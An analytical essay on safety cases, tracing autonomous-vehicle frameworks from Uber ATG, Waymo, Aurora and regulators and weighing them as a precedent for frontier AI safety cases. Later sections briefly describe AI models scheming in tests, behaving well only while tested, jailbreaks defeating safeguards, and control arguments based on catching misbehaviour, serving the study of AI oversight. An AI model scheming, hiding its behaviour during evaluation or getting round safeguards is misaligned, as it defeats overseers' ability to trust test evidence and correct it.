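Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, published its approach in March 2023 in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe it as "a methods paper, not a results paper". The paper explains how Waymo judges whether a safety claim is credible, but does not include Waymo's full set of claims or the evidence for them. ATG had published its claims, but without evidence.

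The method starts from an acceptance criterion, a stated test that the system has to pass. Waymo then has to defend two subclaims, that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. In collision avoidance testing, for example, Waymo puts its software into situations where another road user creates the danger, and compares the results with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. To meet the criterion, the software has to do at least as well as the model across groups of scenarios and types of road user. Waymo has to justify using that model as the benchmark and show that the tests were rigorous and covered enough situations.

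Waymo writes its safety argument in tables rather than GSN diagrams. Each table has a column for the limits of the argument and another for counter-arguments, where the writers must name an alternative and explain why they rejected it. Favarò and colleagues added these columns because Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, had criticized safety cases for encouraging people to collect only the evidence that suits them. ATG could have used such a column to record Hunter's objection to its claim about over-the-air updates.

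The approach also has limits. Waymo employees write and review the case, although the writers are separate from the people who developed the safety methods. Neither the paper nor UL 4600 covers testing with a human specialist on board. Favarò and colleagues concede that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS", and the same caution applies to the Edge Case audit.

Wagner and Carlan write that the initiative of ATG and Aurora prompted safety case work at Waymo, at the truck developers Locomation and TuSimple, and at Zenzic, a British body that supports vehicle testing. They offer no evidence for this causal claim, and Edge Case, which had reviewed ATG's framework and sells help with safety cases, has an interest in its being true. Waymo's 2023 paper traces the company's approach to its own safety framework, published in 2020. Waymo's approach also differs from ATG's in structure. Its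 top goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and it divides hazards into those from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. ATG's example may have made it easier for others to publish, but UL 4600 had existed for three years by the time of Waymo's 2023 paper, and that alone could explain why developers were writing safety cases.

Wagner and Carlan's Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, from 2024, is more similar to ATG's framework. Edge Case published nine levels of claims, while Aurora published four. The argument has three parts: the organisation is trustworthy, it engineered the vehicle properly, and it operates the vehicle properly. Wagner and Carlan show how Aurora's five principles fit into these three parts, which makes the two frameworks compatible but doesn't establish that one was derived from the other. Their top claim is that the system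 is safe enough for "the considered operational design domain", which includes the limit that Jackson had found missing from ATG's version.

The engineering part also shows how a developer could quantify a claim. For each hazard, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of causes that could produce it, and estimate how often each cause will occur. After launch, they compare those estimates with the fleet's data. A large difference means the safety case was wrong somewhere, even if nobody has been hurt. Edge Case kept its templates for the supporting documents private, and the framework did not yet cover cybersecurity.

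None of these publications shows that a vehicle is safe, and driving records are only starting to do so. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. Aurora's 2021 announcement quoted RAND's estimate that proving reliability in terms of deaths and injuries takes hundreds of millions of miles, and Aurora's total is less than half of one percent of 100 million. Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over more than 220 million driverless miles. This is the company's own analysis, but it provides evidence about outcomes, which a safety case alone cannot.

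The comparison gives reason to doubt that openness about safety arguments is a sign of safety. ATG published its claims first but never launched a driverless service. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in Arizona and California when it explained how it was building its formal safety case.

### From voluntary to required

In 2019, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. NHTSA replied in March 2020 and kept them voluntary, despite complaints that many read like marketing. Developers were still publishing them voluntarily in 2026, as Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) shows.

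In December 2020, four days before the sale of ATG became public, NHTSA opened a consultation on a framework for the safety of automated driving systems. Waymo responded in April 2021 by proposing to phase in regulation. In the first phase, according to Favarò and colleagues, each manufacturer would certify its own "detailed and comprehensive safety case". This would have made the safety case a legal requirement but let manufacturers judge their own, much as Beuse had suggested for ATG in 2019.

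By 2023 Beuse was arguing against a mandate. He and Lieu warned that it would turn an "introspective activity" into a box-ticking exercise, and that the threat of enforcement would make the exercise even less useful. Their concern has some merit, because a company that expects a regulator to punish it for admitting a weakness has a reason to leave the weakness out. Waymo's lawyers, for example, would want to edit its column of counter-arguments first.

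British rules on major accident hazards in the chemical industry made safety cases compulsory in the 1980s, and an official inquiry recommended them for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform disaster. Voluntary safety cases can also hide problems, because a company that chooses what to publish can leave out a weakness without anybody noticing.

American federal law has stayed closer to Beuse's position. It forbids vehicles that pose an unreasonable risk, but Beuse and Lieu noted in 2023 that no federal standard set performance requirements for automated driving. Aurora was still calling for federal standards in January 2026, in a post titled *Driverless, Not Ruleless*. NHTSA did make crash reporting mandatory in 2021, so it learns about failures after they happen, but developers still decide whether to write a safety case beforehand and who can read it.

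California requires a permit before testing starts, so a public agency can refuse. The state issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks to Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026 (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Days earlier, the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, had sued to have the new rules repealed.

European regulators give outsiders a larger role. In 2022, the European Union adopted rules for the type approval of fully automated vehicles. Under type approval, an official authority has to approve a design before the manufacturer can sell it. Favarò and colleagues describe a proposal at the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, under which auditors would examine whether a developer's simulations are credible enough to count as evidence. Those auditors could ask how well a test predicts what the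 car will do on the road, a question nobody outside ATG could answer about its rerun of the Tempe crash data. The findings would go to the auditors, but not necessarily to the public.

Britain has applied safety cases to testing with a person at the wheel, the stage at which Elaine Herzberg died. Zenzic's 2021 framework helps developers write safety cases for trials and follow the relevant British standards. Wagner and Carlan report that developers are asked for evidence on the route, other road users and the safety driver, and must argue that they have reduced the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

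## How far the framework is a precedent for AI developers

In 2024, researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended that a developer write a safety case before any major decision, such as releasing a model. An independent reviewer would check the case and pass it to the decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator.

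Buhl and colleagues' worked example is a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The developer has to show that the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year. The safety case relies on an "inability argument", which is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts decide which capabilities would be dangerous, and tests show that the model lacks them. The argument leaves a margin for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case. They do not claim that this sketch would be good enough for a real model.

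There is no documented influence from Uber on this proposal, so the link is an analogy drawn afterwards. Buhl and colleagues cite Waymo's 2023 paper as their example from autonomous vehicles, as well as UL 4600, but not ATG's framework. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) cites neither Uber nor Waymo and takes the idea from its use in six British industries. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does cite the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, but as an example of the harm AI can cause.

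A few citations indirectly link ATG's framework to work on AI safety cases. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, lists ATG's safety case among its references. The collection's second part describes ATG's approach to safe development as the product of a self-review after an accident. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) cites notes from the same project, and Buhl and colleagues cite those templates as a way to make safety cases less work to write. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites the frontier AI proposals alongside Wagner and Carlan's Open Autonomy framework, which discusses ATG's. These citations show that people in the two fields read some of the same work, but not that anyone in AI borrowed from ATG.

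### What AI developers have published

Frontier AI developers publish documents called safety frameworks, which are easy to confuse with ATG's safety case framework. A safety framework is a company's policy for all its models, listing dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one triggers. When Buhl and colleagues wrote their paper, 16 companies had committed to publishing one and four had done so. A safety case must contain an argument that a particular model is safe, which the policy does not provide. It must also give reasons why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

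Britain's AI Security Institute noted in 2024 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included safety cases in their plans for more capable models. Anthropic has also published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (ASL-4 is one of its safety levels). Habli and colleagues welcomed the paper as a preliminary safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the sketches produced in this field as theoretical.

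When developers release a model, they publish a system card that reports its test results. Buhl and colleagues think these cards already contain implicit inability arguments. One example is OpenAI's 2025 card for its gpt-oss models, which Feakins and colleagues cite as evidence that a model will not produce material useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the claim a safety case would put at the top.

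OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, an outside organisation, on tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In 2025 they reported that a training method had cut the rate of scheming in the tests from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Feakins and colleagues treat this as an implicit argument for reducing risk, in which the developer chooses to accept the risk that remains. If a 1 percent rate carried over to ordinary use, there would be 10,000 incidents in a million tasks, and OpenAI would need a further argument that those incidents were harmless or that it would catch them.

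Government bodies have examined some models before release. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested the biological, cyber and software development capabilities of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as well as its safeguards. Habli and colleagues recount that the American institute found that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) could make the model help with potentially harmful requests.

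System cards are almost the opposite of ATG's release, which outlined an argument but gave no evidence. They contain evidence, but readers have to work out which claim each test supports and whether the claims add up to "safe enough". A reader can dispute a test result, but will find it harder than ATG's critics did to notice a danger the developer never considered.

### How well the analogy holds

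ATG had no legal duty to publish its framework, and AI developers' promises to publish safety frameworks are also voluntary. The parallel is weaker in the European Union, where the law already requires frontier developers to manage the risks from their systems. AI developers have a better reason than ATG did to withhold some evidence, because a detailed account of how close a model came to helping with a weapon could be useful to someone who wants to build one. Buhl and colleagues therefore recommend sharing safety cases with governments and considering redacted versions for the public. A redacted safety case would still reveal more than ATG did, provided the redactions left the argument intact.

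Harms from AI models are much harder to count than car crashes, which are frequent enough that Waymo can compare its record with that of human drivers. No operating record could confirm the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' example, an annual chance of disaster below one in ten million. Even if no such disaster ever occurred, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million years of operation (3 ÷ 10⁻⁷). Developers therefore have to measure something else, usually capabilities, and argue that it is a good guide to the danger. Some of the vehicle industry's methods still apply. If a safety case assumes that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer can measure that share after release and reopen the case if it falls.

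A vehicle developer can also limit where its vehicles drive, as Aurora did when it began with deliveries between Dallas and Houston. Developers of general-purpose models can't limit use in the same way. Buhl and colleagues expect most safety cases to cover open-ended use by many people, which makes it virtually impossible to assess every risky situation separately. Developers can still limit who has access, whether users can download the model, and how much it can change before the safety case expires. They may eventually have to approve specific applications instead of general release. Their position is roughly the same as ATG's when it wrote "public roads" in its top claim, except that ATG could easily have been more specific.

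Neither industry has agreed on an acceptable level of risk. Vehicle developers can use human drivers as a benchmark, even if they disagree about how much better a machine should be. A model that writes software, answers medical questions and might help someone plan an attack has no obvious equivalent benchmark. Feakins and colleagues also point out that if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, no probability of it is low enough, and a conventional risk assessment would forbid every release. They suggest the British rule of reducing risk until the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That rule helps with ordinary hazards, but people can still disagree about how much avoiding a catastrophe is worth.

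No reviewer had the power to reject ATG's framework. In the nuclear industry, a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses a plant. AISI described its role as research, advice and "informal evaluation" of sketches, which gives it no power to stop a release. In the self-regulatory version of the scheme that Buhl and colleagues propose, an internal team reviews the case and senior management decides. Aurora's Safety Review Board works in much the same way and has the same weakness. Buhl and colleagues warn decision-makers not to rely heavily on safety cases until reviewers have enough expertise.

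A publishing norm should spread more easily among AI developers, since only a handful of companies work at the frontier. However, these companies have been more willing to copy each other's policies than to publish full arguments about particular models. Frontier AI also lacks a counterpart to UL 4600. Feakins and colleagues note that the field has no established standards from which developers could derive their safety requirements.

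The biggest difference is that an AI model might behave differently when it is being tested. ATG never had to deal with this, because a car behaves the same way whether or not its engineers are testing it. Researchers worry that a capable model could recognise a test and behave well only until it is released, in which case good test results would be poor evidence of safety.

Clymer and colleagues consider arguments designed for the problem. In one, the developer trains a model to maximise a reward, which is 0.9 by default and rises to at most 1 if the model completes its task. If the developer catches the model attempting something catastrophic, the reward drops to 0. If *p* is the chance of catching it, the average reward for misbehaving is at most 1 − *p*, which is better than 0.9 only if *p* is below 0.1. The argument works only if the model is trying to maximise the reward, and the developer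 would need separate evidence for this. Clymer and colleagues rate the argument's maximum strength as moderate.

They also propose a way to test the developers. Evaluators train one model to misbehave on a narrow set of inputs and another to behave well on all inputs. The developers must then tell the two apart using only inputs on which both behave the same. Passing this test would be stronger evidence than ATG's rerun of the Tempe crash data, in which the engineers already knew the answer.

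### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly justify a single decision to deploy, on the grounds that tests of the finished model found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not because "when planes are tested they do not crash".

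They point out, for example, that one published template places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. They also object to a suggestion by AISI researchers that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a safe organisation matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

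The Trustworthy branch of ATG's framework is a useful precedent for AI developers because it covered the company's own management. Under a similar branch, an AI developer that relies on staff to review flagged conversations would have to show that it checks whether they do so.

The critique is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to sketch the safety case while planning a training run and to keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the treatment too brief. The top claim in their own example is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". This absolute claim conflicts with their argument elsewhere in the paper that some risk always remains and that somebody has to accept it.

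Another York paper, by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, had already offered an alternative in 2025, the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. Habli is an author of both papers, so they are not independent. The top level of the argument covers ethics, including who benefits from a system and who bears the risk. The next level covers the whole system in its setting, including the people who operate it and whether they rely on it too much. The bottom level covers the AI models inside the system, with separate templates for models built for one purpose and for general-purpose models.

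Their clearest example is a model that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can badly harm a patient. The researchers checked 2,160 cases and found that the model recommended a large change in 35 percent of them, compared with 3 percent for clinicians. They then penalized any change above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in training, and gave the model information about how the dose was changing. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8 percent of the same cases. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so a developer would have to justify the difference in a safety case. But the researchers changed the training in direct response to a danger to patients, a link that Feakins and colleagues find missing in frontier AI.

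The method works well here because the researchers knew what the model was for. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues recommend first making sure the model does nothing that would be alarming in any setting, such as hiding its behaviour during tests. Developers would then assess safety once someone has chosen a use. A hospital that adopts a chatbot to advise on doses could write a case like the one for sepsis. It is less clear who would write one when the public uses the same chatbot for whatever they like. The general-purpose part of the BIG argument is adapted from Clymer and colleagues' proposal, so it has the same unsolved problems.

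### Do safety cases give false assurance?

Critics, including Nancy Leveson, have long argued that safety cases make people feel safer than they should, because they are very hard to write well and their flaws are hard to spot. The standard example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The review that followed warned that safety cases could turn into paperwork that does little for safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

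Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that few studies have measured whether they are. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has proved that they work.

Buhl and colleagues reply that writing an argument down makes it easier to attack. Stating an assumption gives reviewers something specific to dispute, when it might otherwise go unchallenged for years. The reaction to ATG's framework supports them, since Hunter and Grazebrook raised their objections from the outline alone. Both would have had little to dispute if ATG had published only another self-assessment. But they could attack only the logic. A company could answer every objection to its logic and still have poor evidence, and outsiders couldn't tell.

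Some methods make criticism part of the safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues ask those writing a case to add "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, and show how they dealt with each one. The researchers also held workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. AISI wants developers to include results from red teams, which try to break a system's safeguards. It adds that a red team's failure is reassuring only if the team was skilled and had a good reason to succeed, so the developer also has to argue that both were true.

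Clymer and colleagues go further and suggest that regulators read a "risk case", written by someone else, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither objection shows that a second document would fail in AI, where experts disagree far more about the dangers. But whoever wrote the risk case would need access to the developer's evidence.
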